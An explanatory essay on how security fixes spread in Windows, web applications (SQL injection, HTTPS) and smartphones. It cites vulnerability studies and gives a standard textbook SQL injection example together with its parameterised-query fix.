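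This is better evidence for the weak claim than Windows 95 is. Microsoft had written the protection and put it on users' machines, but left it off by default for almost three years. It protected few people because few knew they could turn it on. Users needed a secure default, a protective setting that is on unless the user turns it off. When Microsoft changed the default, some applications stopped working until their makers or users made exceptions for them.

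Service Pack 2 also made automatic updates harder to ignore. Microsoft recompiled much of XP with a tool that adds checks against a common memory error, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. This kind of change protects many pieces of code at once, including code whose flaws nobody has found. Anderson saw it as one of the few ways to overcome a defender's disadvantage in software with a million bugs, where the defender has to find them all and an attacker needs only one.

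### The Security Development Lifecycle and Vista

From 2004, Microsoft required most of its products to follow a fixed procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle. Before writing code, a team lists the ways an attacker could reach each part of the product. Programmers avoid a set of functions known to cause memory errors, and automated tools search their code for mistakes. Testers feed the finished program malformed data, and a separate security team reviews it before release. Each step delays the product, but by 2004 Microsoft had dominated its market for years.

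Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007, was the first version of desktop Windows to go through the whole procedure. It also dealt with the problem of administrator accounts by running even an administrator's programs with limited powers until the user approved a request for more. Many older applications were written to run with full powers, so they triggered these requests or failed. Users disliked the interruptions, and a large share stayed on XP until Windows 7 came out in 2009.

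The security lag for Windows therefore depends on the attack. For network worms, a reasonable date for wide adoption is about 2000, when internet connections became common in homes. Large-scale harm came in 2001. The fix was available that year, became the default in 2004, and probably reached most users by 2006 or 2007, about six years after wide adoption.

Windows NT, which had the fix for programs with unlimited powers, went on sale in 1993, before the problem spread. Windows 95 came into wide use in the two or three years after its release, and the Chernobyl virus did its damage in 1999. Most PCs ran XP by about 2005, but most home users still had administrator accounts. So on a strict reading, the fix reached the majority only around 2011, when Vista and Windows 7 together overtook XP, about fifteen years after Windows 95 became common.

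### What the counts of flaws can show

Ten years after the memo, Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reported that experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become considerably harder to break into. The most quoted figures behind this view come from Microsoft, which said that people had found 66 flaws in Vista in its first year, compared with 119 in XP, a reduction of 45%.

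Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, disputed the comparison. They took the 119 to be the number of flaws found in XP while Vista was new, when attackers had been studying XP for six years. They counted only 28 in XP's own first year, so Vista had more than twice as many known flaws at the same age. However, Microsoft's publicity for the Security Development Lifecycle presented both of its figures as totals one year after release. If so, the two counts for XP's first year, 119 and 28, differ by a factor of about four. Counts can differ this much because counters use different databases and rules for what to include. Neither comparison allows for the number of people looking for flaws, which grew a great deal between 2001 and 2007.

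Specialists had warned against this use of the numbers. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), an analysis of the main public catalogue of flaws, points out that the reports come from many researchers with different interests, who look wherever they like. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) argued that a long history of bugs is a poor guide to how secure a product is now. He preferred to ask how thoroughly people had examined it, who they were, and how complicated the latest flaws were. His example was the mail program Sendmail, which had a terrible reputation although the flaws people had recently found in it were complicated and hard to spot.

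A count of flaws also doesn't reflect measures that leave a flaw in place but can make it much less useful to an attacker. Ozment and Schechter give two examples from OpenBSD, one that detects certain memory errors as they happen and one that places data at unpredictable locations in memory. Service Pack 2 and Vista included measures of this kind, so a count could understate Microsoft's progress as easily as exaggerate it.

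Infection rates are closer to what users care about. Microsoft collected them with a clean-up tool that ran every month on hundreds of millions of PCs, and its reports from those years show lower rates for Vista than for XP. The comparison is imperfect because criminals were still writing malware mainly for XP, which had more users. It seems very likely that Windows became harder to attack between 2001 and 2007, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

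### Whether software becomes safer with age

If repairing software makes it safer, people should find fewer flaws in a given body of code over time. Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD because its public records show every change to the code and because its developers' care made improvement more likely. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD had not improved, less careful projects presumably had not either.

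They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005. For each one, they searched old versions of the code by hand to find the release that had introduced it. Eighty-seven were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the data suggests that people were finding an old flaw about every 20 days at the start and about every 42 days at the end. It also suggests that people had found about 68% of the old flaws, which would leave around 40 undiscovered after seven and a half years.

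Security therefore improved, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people reported had remained unknown for at least 2.6 years. Newer code did not consistently have fewer flaws per line than older code. The rate was highest in version 2.4, which added new encryption software, perhaps because flaw hunters look hardest at code that provides security. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how hard people were searching. If people had lost interest in OpenBSD, the reports would have fallen in the same way.

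The result also conflicts with Rescorla's for Windows. He had looked at four operating systems and found no convincing decline in three of them, including Windows NT 4.0. Ozment and Schechter blamed his database, which did not reliably record when a flaw had first entered a product. Their criticism is fair, but the question remains open for NT because nobody outside Microsoft could trace flaws through its private code as they had done for OpenBSD.

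In a much larger study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how long 5,914 catalogued flaws had been in the code before they were repaired. The flaws came from eleven open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox and Chromium browsers. They dated each flaw from the history of the lines that its repair changed. The estimate for a single flaw can easily be wrong by more than two years, but the errors largely cancel out in averages over many flaws.

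The average flaw survived for about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium to more than seven in the encryption library OpenSSL and almost nine in the network tool Tcpdump. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws still in the code after t days is

S(t) = e^(−t/1501)

Half of the flaws were gone after 1,041 days, a little under three years. About 30% lasted more than five years and 9% more than ten. With a distribution of this shape, a flaw that has survived for five years is no more likely to be found in the next year than one added yesterday. These figures leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

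The average lifetime of a flaw also rose by about 43 days a year. One optimistic explanation is that developers now add few new flaws, so those that remain to be fixed are old. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought this unlikely because it should have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, which stayed exponential as the average grew. They thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them. Even so, flawed code did not last as long as other code, and in Chromium the gap widened over time, which they interpreted as a sign of maturity.

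*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found similar average lifespans, of 847 to 1,473 days, across several collections of open-source packages.

These results are compatible with the decline in OpenBSD, because that decline concerned only flaws already present in 1998, while a product that keeps growing also gains new ones. New versions also usually reuse old code. According to Clark and colleagues, 61% of the flaws in Vista came from earlier versions of Windows, and 40% of those dated back to Windows 2000.

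### The honeymoon period

Clark and colleagues studied security flaws in newly released software. Most ordinary bugs turn up soon after a product goes on sale, because users quickly run into the obvious ones. If security flaws followed the same pattern, software would be most dangerous in its first weeks.

To test this, they collected the release dates of 700 versions of 38 popular products, including Windows, several web browsers and common server programs. They matched these with exploitable flaws that became public between 1999 and early 2008. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. If the first interval was longer, they said the version had a honeymoon.

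The first interval was longer than the second for 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%. The median version went 110 days before anybody published a flaw in it. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases.

They attribute the quiet start to unfamiliarity. An attacker has to learn how a program works before finding a way in, and the same knowledge and tools then make the next flaw easier to find. News of a first flaw may also attract other attackers. The evidence for this comes from reused code. In 77% of cases, the first flaw in a new version was also in an older one, so it had escaped notice for at least one whole release. When the first flaw was in new code, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high, which suggests that attackers need less time with code they already know.

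The effect is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. If people found flaws at random and at a steady rate, the first interval would be the longer one in 50% of versions, and the median ratio would be 1. The actual share, 62%, is clearly higher, but the yearly figures range from 71% in 2002 to 49% in 2004. Many of the 700 versions are also successive releases of the same product and share much of their code, so they are not 700 independent tests.

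The headline figures also leave out the versions that had no honeymoon. About 21% of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out, and the vendor had released it without fixing them. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median wait fell from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio fell to 1.0, the value expected from a steady rate. On the day Microsoft released Windows 7, for example, several viruses written for XP already worked on it. The study is still good evidence against the idea that security flaws come out fastest at the start, but it does not show that every new product gets a quiet period.

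### How a quiet start can pass for security

The number of reported flaws depends on how many exist and how many people are looking for them. Suppose a new product has 1,000 flaws and 10 people looking for them, while an old one has 200 flaws and 500 people looking. If each searcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any given flaw in a month, the new product will produce about one report a month and the old one about ten. Someone who judged security by these reports would conclude that the new product is ten times as secure, although it has five times as many flaws.

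More people tend to look for flaws in a product as its number of users grows. The Register (2006) described research that fitted an S-shaped curve to the monthly discoveries of flaws. People found few flaws just after a release, when few people used or understood the product, and the pace increased as both numbers grew. XP fits this pattern if one accepts the count of 28 flaws in its first year. It seemed to have few problems in 2002, but in 2003 Blaster infected it on a vast scale through a flaw that had been there since its release.

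Shi and colleagues warn that the latest versions of OpenBSD and Firefox in their data may look safer than they are, because many of the flaws in those versions are not yet known. Half of the OpenBSD flaws they studied went unpatched for more than 477 days. A graph of known flaws per version will therefore usually slope downwards at the end, even if developers have not improved.

Knowing how much effort it takes to find the next flaw would be more useful. Schechter had earlier proposed a market in undiscovered flaws, in which the price would show roughly how much skilled labour it takes to find a new one. If a product had few reported flaws but new ones sold for a low price, that would mean few people had examined it. When he and Ozment published their study in 2006, several organisations were already buying flaws, but they kept their prices secret.

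## The web: SQL injection and unencrypted pages

While Microsoft was repairing Windows, the web had two serious flaws. SQL injection let visitors give commands to a website's database, and unencrypted connections let strangers read or alter pages on their way to the visitor. Engineers had a good fix for each before most people were online. By about 2020 browsers loaded nearly all pages over encrypted connections, but criminals still steal data through SQL injection.

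### How a visitor's text becomes a command

Most large sites keep their customers, orders and messages in a database, and their programs send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site lets visitors look up the owner of a phone number. Its program has most of the command ready and adds whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types 5551212, the database receives this line and returns one name:

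`SELECT name FROM phonebook WHERE number = 5551212`

A visitor who types "5551212 OR 1=1" changes the command:

`SELECT name FROM phonebook WHERE number = 5551212 OR 1=1`

One always equals one, so every entry meets the condition and the database returns every name in the book. This attack, called SQL injection, works because the database receives a single line of text with nothing to mark where the program's words end and a stranger's begin. Blue boxes exploited the same weakness in the telephone network. Depending on the database, an attacker may also be able to change records, delete them or run other programs.

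A parameterised query keeps the two apart. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the visitor's text belongs:

`SELECT name FROM phonebook WHERE number = ?`

The database works out what the command does and receives the visitor's text separately, so the text can't change the command. If the text is "5551212 OR 1=1", the database treats all of it as a phone number and finds no match.

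Many programmers tried to clean the visitor's text instead, which is a weaker defense. SQL puts quotation marks around names, so an attacker has to close the quotation before adding a command to a name. One of Microsoft's early web tools prevented this by doubling every quotation mark a visitor typed. But SQL does not put quotation marks around numbers, so an attacker could add a command to a phone number without typing a quotation mark. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency and the federal police, calls such cleaning brittle and easy to bypass.

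Placeholders can stand for a value but not for the name of a table in the database. Some programs take that name from the visitor too, and the programmer then has to check it against a list of permitted names.

### A fix older than the attack

Placeholders existed before anyone had published SQL injection. Microsoft's ODBC, a standard way for programs to talk to databases, had them in its first version in the early 1990s, according to the manual page for *SQLBindParameter*. *JDBC* (Hamilton and Cattell, 1997), the equivalent specification for Java, gives an example in which a program prepares one command and runs it ten times with different values. The example is in the chapter on passing parameters, while the chapter on security deals mainly with programs that a browser downloads from strangers.

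The first public description of SQL injection is usually dated to 25 December 1998. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article for the hackers' magazine Phrack, rain.forest.puppy (1998) showed how a visitor to a website could add commands to a query on Microsoft's database server. He advised programmers to check that numbers contained only digits and, best of all, to pass visitors' text to the database as parameters. A colleague had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem, though his account is the only evidence of that reply. He also found the flaw in a sample file that came with Microsoft's web server, but an attacker needed the database password to exploit it there.

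In February 2000 the same hacker, signing himself rfp, described how he had used the flaw against a real discussion forum. Within days, *DBI bind values* (Setzer, 2000) recommended the fix, placeholders, to readers of a security mailing list. MySQL, a free database popular with small sites, did not introduce its own version of parameterised queries until 2004, though libraries such as the one Setzer used could imitate them before then by cleaning the text automatically.

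The large thefts came later. In 2004 a hacker used SQL injection to break into CardSystems, an American payment processor, and exposed the details of tens of millions of cards. In 2009 American prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and two others with using SQL injection to steal more than 130 million card numbers from the processor Heartland and other companies.

In 2023, 25 years after the Phrack article, a criminal group called Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data from customers of MOVEit, a commercial product that organisations use to send each other large files. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports that the security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people. The customers could hardly have prevented the attack, since only MOVEit's maker could change how the program built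 its queries. Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024) names the attack as the reason for the government's alert.

### Why a cheap fix took decades to spread

A parameterised query is usually no harder to write than an unsafe one, but programmers have to use one every time. Suppose an application has 2,000 queries that include visitors' text, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being written safely. The chance that all 2,000 are safe is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. An attacker needs to find only one unsafe query, and millions of developers have written applications like this.

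Many of those developers did not know about the danger. In his 2001 talk *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, Litchfield blamed the flaw on programmers who misunderstood the problem or had never heard of it. In eWeek's *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection*, the columnist admitted he had written vulnerable code himself before people knew better.

Teaching material did not help much. Winand, in *Parameterized Queries*, observes that most SQL textbooks skip parameterized queries. *Binding Parameters with JDBC*, a handbook excerpt from Safari Books Online, does teach placeholders, but recommends them for speed. A student who learned that lesson would have had no reason to use placeholders in a query that was already fast enough.

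Even the advice about speed was inconsistent. Setzer said that placeholders could make a program much faster, but Peppler (2001), writing to a mailing list for Perl programmers, warned that on Sybase databases they were slower than a plain query. Both can be true, because preparing a command takes time, which a program recovers if it runs the command often, but a web page may run each query only once per visit.

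Programmers also had to learn a different method for each combination of language and database. rain forest puppy (2000) complained that people kept telling him about a feature of their favourite product that solved part of the problem, when the whole industry needed to stop trusting visitors' input. Some popular tools made the unsafe method the easy one. PHP, the language behind a large share of small sites, at first came with MySQL functions that had no placeholders. Its developers added better ones in 2004 but did not remove the originals until December 2015.

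Old code is the other reason. Companies rarely rewrite pages that still work, and they sometimes forget that the pages exist. In October 2015 an attacker took the details of about 157,000 customers of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, through web pages that TalkTalk had acquired when it bought a rival in 2009. According to the British data protection regulator, TalkTalk did not know that these pages were still online.

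This only partly supports the weak claim that early sellers underinvest in security. Microsoft's reported reply fits the claim well, but many of the people who wrote vulnerable pages were building a site for a shop or a school and copying the examples they had, rather than rushing to win a market.

### Where SQL injection stands now

The two best-known rankings seem to conflict. SQL injection rose from third to second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs the main public catalogues of flaws for the American government. Injection of all kinds fell from third to fifth in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) from OWASP, an association of web security specialists. It had been first in OWASP's 2010, 2013 and 2017 editions.

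They differ mainly because they count different things. MITRE ranks weaknesses by how often they appear in published records and how severe they are, and its 2025 list covers 39,080 records. Each flaw gets one record, whether the product has thousands of customers or hardly any users. An April 2026 entry in GCVE (2026), another public catalogue, reports SQL injection in a program called Vehicle Showroom Management System 1.0. Only four of the SQL injection flaws behind MITRE's ranking were in the American government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, compared with 20 for a related weakness that lets attackers run operating system commands.

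OWASP's contributors tested more than 2.8 million applications and counted how many had each weakness at least once. This count is closer to what a visitor would want to know, although companies that pay for testing are probably more careful than average. OWASP describes SQL injection as rare but severe.

heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* offers a convincing reason for the decline. Many developers no longer write SQL themselves. They use a shared library, such as Hibernate or Entity Framework, which writes the queries for them and normally uses parameters. A developer who has never heard of SQL injection can therefore avoid it by accident, which makes these libraries a kind of secure default.

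It is hard to say when the fix reached most users. Database-driven sites were in wide use by about 2000, and the safer libraries probably became the norm for new sites some time in the 2010s, which suggests a security lag of roughly ten to fifteen years. The true lag may be longer, because a person's details may be in a hundred different databases, and one badly written site is enough to expose them.

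### What HTTPS protects

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages as plain text. Whoever runs a café's wireless network, the internet provider, or a government that taps the cable can read a page or change it before the visitor sees it, for example by inserting advertisements or malware.

HTTPS sends the same pages through an encrypted connection. According to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), nobody in between can read the page or alter it without detection, and the browser can check that it has reached the right site. For this check, the site presents a certificate, a digital document in which an organisation the browser trusts confirms that the site's key belongs to its address.

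Even with HTTPS, an observer can see roughly how much data passes and often the name of the site. HTTPS also doesn't protect the site itself, so an attacker can still send SQL commands through the encrypted connection.

### Twenty years without encryption

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, introduced the encryption behind HTTPS in about 1995 under the name SSL. Online shops soon used it for payments, so the most valuable data had some protection. Most other pages remained unencrypted for another twenty years.

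Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, attributes the delay in adopting HTTPS to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. The site's owner had to buy a certificate, install it and renew it before it expired, while the visitor got most of the benefit and seldom noticed when a site had no certificate. British banks had been careless about cash machine fraud for the same reason.

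Encryption also needed more computing power, which mattered on 1990s servers. For years, each encrypted site needed its own internet address because the server had to present a certificate before receiving the name of the site the visitor wanted. An extension from 2003 solved this, but Internet Explorer on Windows XP never supported it. A host who relied on the extension would have shown certificate errors to many visitors while XP remained popular.

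Advertising was another obstacle to adopting HTTPS. If an encrypted page loads a script over plain HTTP, an attacker can change the script and take control of the page, so browsers block such scripts. A newspaper that moved to HTTPS before its advertising suppliers did could lose its advertisements. In *The encrypted web is coming*, Helme considered this one of the biggest things holding sites back, and added that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as an expensive extra.

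Some of the fears were exaggerated, at least by the 2010s. YouTube told its users that HTTPS had improved video streaming, because equipment along the route could no longer tamper with the data. Justia (2017) reported from a Google developer conference that the technology site CNET had worried about speed, search ranking and advertising income, but found that all three improved after it switched. Google was promoting HTTPS and chose the speakers, so it was unlikely to invite a site that had had a bad experience.

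The harm was also hard to see until October 2010, when the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on an open wireless network take over other people's Facebook accounts. Facebook encrypted its login page, but not the code it sent afterwards to identify the user. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance. Felt and colleagues say that many large sites moved to HTTPS after the public learned of tampering and surveillance.

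### The growth of encrypted browsing

Felt and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Mozilla, measured the change with data from the Chrome and Firefox browsers. By February 2017, most desktop browsing was encrypted, and the share had risen by more than ten percentage points in 2016. On Android phones, Chrome users still spent more time on unencrypted sites. The researchers suspected this was because people used apps for email and social networks, which left the less popular sites for the browser.

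The exact share of browsing that is encrypted depends on what one counts. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search Google, which is encrypted, and then read the same nine unencrypted pages. One opens each page in a new tab, so she loads Google once and 10% of her page loads are encrypted. The other presses the "Back" button after each page and loads Google again, so about half of his are. Felt and colleagues therefore also measured how long people spent looking at each kind of page.

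HTTPS was much less common when measured by sites than by page visits. Half of the top sites still used HTTP by default in early 2017, although the number using HTTPS by default had doubled in a year. Most small sites didn't support HTTPS at all. A year later, Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) also found that most page visits were encrypted because a minority of popular sites had adopted HTTPS.

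In Google's later figures for Chrome, the share of encrypted pages kept growing until about 2020, then levelled off at 95 to 99%, depending on the device. If the web came into wide use around 2000, the security lag for unencrypted pages was about 17 years, even though encryption was available from the start.

### What made websites switch

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the site's server can obtain and renew them without human help. To confirm that the program controls the site's address, Let's Encrypt asks it to put a particular file on the site, then checks that the file is there. By January 2017, Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates.

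The pressure to encrypt came from browser makers, which began to reserve some new features for encrypted pages. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started to warn users who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every HTTP page "Not secure". Google had favoured HTTPS sites in its search rankings since 2014, though it called this "a very lightweight signal".

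Nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes, but their dates help distinguish them. Encrypted browsing was already growing in 2014 and 2015, before Let's Encrypt opened, and it passed half of desktop browsing just as the first warnings appeared. The early growth must therefore have come mostly from large sites, which could afford certificates and had been embarrassed by the news about surveillance. Google's search ranking signal may have helped, but probably not much if it was as weak as the company said.

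Let's Encrypt and the browser warnings better explain why smaller sites switched next. The two probably depended on each other. If browsers had put warnings on small sites while certificates were expensive, they would have angered many owners who couldn't easily comply. But many owners would have had little reason to get even a free certificate without the warnings. In October 2025 Google announced a plan to go further and, from October 2026, have Chrome ask users for permission before it first opens any public site without HTTPS.

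### Why browsers could push only one of the fixes

A browser can detect whether a page is encrypted as soon as it connects, so its maker can warn every visitor. This removes the information problem behind a lemons market, at least for encryption. The problem remains for SQL injection, because neither browsers nor visitors can see how a site builds its database queries.

HTTPS also took less work for site owners than fixing SQL injection. Every site had to change, but a hosting company could switch HTTPS on for thousands of customers at once, and the owners did not have to find and rewrite hundreds of separate lines of code. A handful of browser makers could agree on a deadline, and one issuer could supply certificates to anyone who asked. This is an argument for having a few powerful companies, although they also had to want the change. Google's income came largely from the web, so it had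 good reason to want people to trust the web.

No company has comparable power over the people who write database queries. The makers of popular programming tools come closest, because they can make safe queries the default in new projects, but they cannot fix an application written in 2003 that nobody has updated since.

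## Smartphones: iPhone and Android

Apple and Google designed their phone systems after two decades of PC viruses, and neither had to keep old phone applications working. Of the five cases, smartphones best support the view that later generations of a product are safer. The first iPhone, which went on sale on 29 June 2007, was easy to take over. By 2024, a company that buys hacking techniques was offering up to $7 million for one that could take over an iPhone.

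### Taking over the first iPhone

Within three weeks of the iPhone's launch, three consultants had built a web page that stole data from a phone that opened it. Miller, Honoroff and Mason (2007), in *Security Evaluation of Apple's iPhone*, explain that they fed the Safari browser malformed data until it crashed, then used the flaw behind the crash to run their own code. The page made an unmodified phone send text messages, contacts, call history and voicemail information to their server. A second page made the phone vibrate, and they said the same method could have dialled numbers or recorded audio. Independent Security Evaluators' *Iphone* (2007), the firm's own account, says the project took two weeks of part-time work.

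A flaw in the browser exposed the whole phone because every program that handled network data ran as the superuser, an account with full control of the system. Two other weaknesses made the attack easier to write. The phone put code and data at the same memory addresses every time, so an attacker knew where to find them, and it let programs run instructions from memory meant for data. Windows Vista, which had gone on sale five months earlier, had defences against both. Apple left out protections that engineers already knew how to provide, which is good evidence for the weak claim. In CRN's *iPhone Hacker Slams Apple Security*, Miller called Apple negligent.

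Apple had at least limited the ways an attacker could get into the iPhone. The phone ran no third-party applications, accepted no incoming network connections and left risky extras such as Flash out of its browser. Miller and colleagues gave Apple credit for this but were less impressed by the restrictions on the phone's file system. Those restrictions did little against a remote attacker but helped keep the iPhone exclusive to the operator AT&T, so they fit Anderson's phrase "security for someone else".

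Apple patched the flaw within about two weeks. In early 2008 it moved most of the main applications out of the superuser account and into a single shared account. Miller told Cult of Mac that an attacker who took over one application could therefore still access the others.

### Protections added by generation

In October 2007 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, announced that outside developers could write iPhone applications starting the following year. He said Apple needed the time to open the phone to developers while protecting its users from viruses. When the App Store opened in July 2008, the phone kept each outside application away from the others' files, which engineers call sandboxing, so a malicious game could not rewrite another program the way it could on Windows 95. Apple also reviewed and digitally signed each application before selling it, and the phone would not run code without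 a valid signature.

These protections were in place about four years before most Americans with a mobile phone had a smartphone, which counts against the strong claim. They also don't fit Anderson's account of young platforms, because they made extra work for developers whom Apple wanted to attract. But Apple was in an unusual position, because the iPhone was already selling well without outside applications and developers had no old iPhone programs that a sandbox would break. Apple also took 30% of what developers earned through the store, so the controls that protected users also protected its commission.

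Apple's review sometimes missed malicious code. In 2015 many developers in China used a tampered copy of Apple's programming tool, which put malicious code into their applications, and Apple approved about 2,500 of these applications. According to Apple emails disclosed in a later lawsuit, 128 million users were affected. The sandbox still worked, so the code could not take over the phones or read other applications' files.

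Defences against attacks like Miller's took longer. Most are exploit mitigations, which leave a flaw in place but make it harder to use. The 2008 software was supposed to stop applications from running instructions in data memory, but ITPro's *MacBook hacker reveals potential iPhone security hole* reported Miller's claim that he could still run code there on version 2.2.1. In 2007, Miller and colleagues had recommended randomising memory addresses, but Apple did not add this until March 2011.

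Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the later mitigations. Since 2018, iPhone chips have added a cryptographic check to the addresses that determine which code runs next, so that the phone can detect whether an attacker has changed them. All models of the iPhone 17, released in 2025, also give blocks of memory secret tags, and a program needs the right tag to use a block. If it runs past the end of its own block, or goes back to one that the system has since reused, the tags don't match and the phone stops the program. Apple's researchers tried earlier real attacks against this system and could not get any of them to work, but Apple was testing its own product.

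In 2013 the iPhone 5s introduced a separate processor that protects the encryption keys and checks passcodes. Each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so without other limits a machine could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. The processor therefore imposes longer and longer waits after wrong guesses. A thief can't avoid the waits by copying the phone's storage to a faster computer, because decrypting it requires a key that never leaves the chip.

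Updates also became faster. Until October 2011, owners had to connect an iPhone to a computer to update it. Apple now sends each update over the air to all supported models at once, without waiting for the phone companies. In June 2025, nine months after the release of iOS 18, Apple reported that 82% of iPhones ran it.

### Android's slow updates

Android phones, which went on sale in 2008, also had a sandbox from the start. But Google wrote the system and other companies made most of the phones. To fix a flaw, Google had to send a patch to the phone maker, which adapted it to each model and often had to wait for a chip maker's code. A network operator might then test the update before its customers got it.

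*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) measured the delay. Volunteers had installed an app on 20,400 phones and tablets that recorded each day which version of Android they were running. The researchers checked these versions against 11 critical flaws that affected Android regardless of the manufacturer. They classed a device as "secure" if its version had none of the flaws known at the time, and "insecure" if its version had a known flaw and it had received no update that might have fixed it. A device was "maybe secure" if its version had a known flaw but it had received an update that might have included a fix without changing the version number.

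They found that an average of 87.7% of devices were insecure between July 2011 and July 2015, excluding the uncertain group. The insecure share of all devices would be lower, since some of the excluded devices had presumably received a fix. But the volunteers had newer versions of Android than users in general, according to Google's data, so the typical user's device was probably less secure than the typical volunteer's.

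Manufacturers caused most of the delay. After a new version first appeared on a particular model, half of that model's devices had it within 30 days, but Android versions overall took 350 days to reach half of all devices. Users therefore installed updates fairly quickly once they were available, but the average device received only 1.26 updates a year.

Thomas and colleagues saw a lemons market here, because a manufacturer knew whether it would keep updating a phone and the buyer did not. They proposed a score out of ten to help buyers compare manufacturers:

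score = 4f + 3u + 6/(1 + e^m)

Here f is the share of a manufacturer's devices without known critical flaws, u is the share running its latest version, and m is the average number of known flaws that the manufacturer has not fixed on any device. Google's own Nexus devices, which got updates directly from Google, had f = 0.39, u = 0.48 and m = 0.56, for a score of about 5.2. This means that 61% of Nexus devices had a known critical flaw. All other devices together scored 2.7.

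A phone can be exposed without having been hacked. Light Blue Touchpaper's *87% of Android devices insecure because manufacturers fail to provide security updates*, the researchers' summary of their work, says that Google had done a good job of reducing many of the risks, and advises people to install applications only from Google's store. Google's figures for 2018 support this advice. Google found harmful applications on 0.08% of devices that used only its store, and on 0.68% of those that also installed applications from elsewhere. Both figures are minimums, because a scanner can't count malware it doesn't recognise.

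### What Google changed after 2015

In July 2015 researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of flaws that let an attacker break into an Android phone by sending it a video message. Google began publishing monthly security fixes that August. In 2017 it separated the core of Android from the chip makers' code, so that phone makers could update either one without waiting for the other. Since 2019 it has also sent fixes for some parts of the system straight to phones through its app store.

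Support lasts longer too. Google and Samsung now promise seven years of updates for their leading models, and since June 2025 the European Union has required manufacturers to offer updates for at least five years after they stop selling a model. But in 2025 Google began to hold many of the less urgent fixes for larger quarterly releases. This helps manufacturers that can't keep up with a monthly schedule, but it leaves some flaws open for longer.

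According to Google, about 42% of Android devices in December 2025 still ran version 12 or older, for which the company no longer issued full security patches. Phones with newer versions may also lack the latest patches. *Hackers Target iPhones and Android Phones* (Gonzales, 2026) describes an attack, reported in November 2026, in which suspected Russian spies put malicious code on legitimate websites to attack Android phones through flaws in the Chrome browser and Qualcomm's graphics drivers. Patches existed for both flaws, but phones without them were still at risk. Google can update Chrome directly, but most owners have to wait for their phone's manufacturer to send them a new driver.

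### Fewer memory errors

Google has also changed how it writes Android. Much of the system is written in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such mistakes before the program runs. Google has increasingly used Rust and other memory-safe languages for new code, rather than rewriting all the old code.

Google found 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of all Android flaws over six years. If the two sets of figures cover the same flaws, the number of other flaws rose from about 70 to as many as 158, while the total fell by at least 29%. In 2025, memory-safety flaws dropped below 20% of the total for the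 first time.

The decline began while most of the old code was still in use. That makes sense if flaws disappear from old code at a fairly steady rate, as Alexopoulos and colleagues found in other projects. If developers stop adding new flaws, the total should fall even if the old code remains in use.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code, which was about five million lines long, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and researchers have had much longer to search the older code. But even ten flaws in the Rust code would leave a 500-fold difference, which is too large to be just a honeymoon effect.

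Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google withdrew larger Rust changes only about a quarter as often as larger C++ ones. A company racing to release a product would then have little reason to choose C++, the less secure language, at least once its programmers had learned Rust. However, these figures come from Google, which has promoted the switch to Rust, and don't cover the proprietary code that phone and chip makers add.

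### What a phone exploit costs

The prices that Schechter wanted to use as a measure of security started to become public in 2015, when Zerodium, which bought exploits and supplied them to governments, began advertising what it paid. That year it offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone through a web page or text message. By 2019 it offered $2 million for an iPhone attack that needed no action from the victim, and $2.5 million for a similar Android attack. In 2024 a competitor, Crowdfense, offered up to $7 million for iPhone attacks and up to $5 million for Android attacks.

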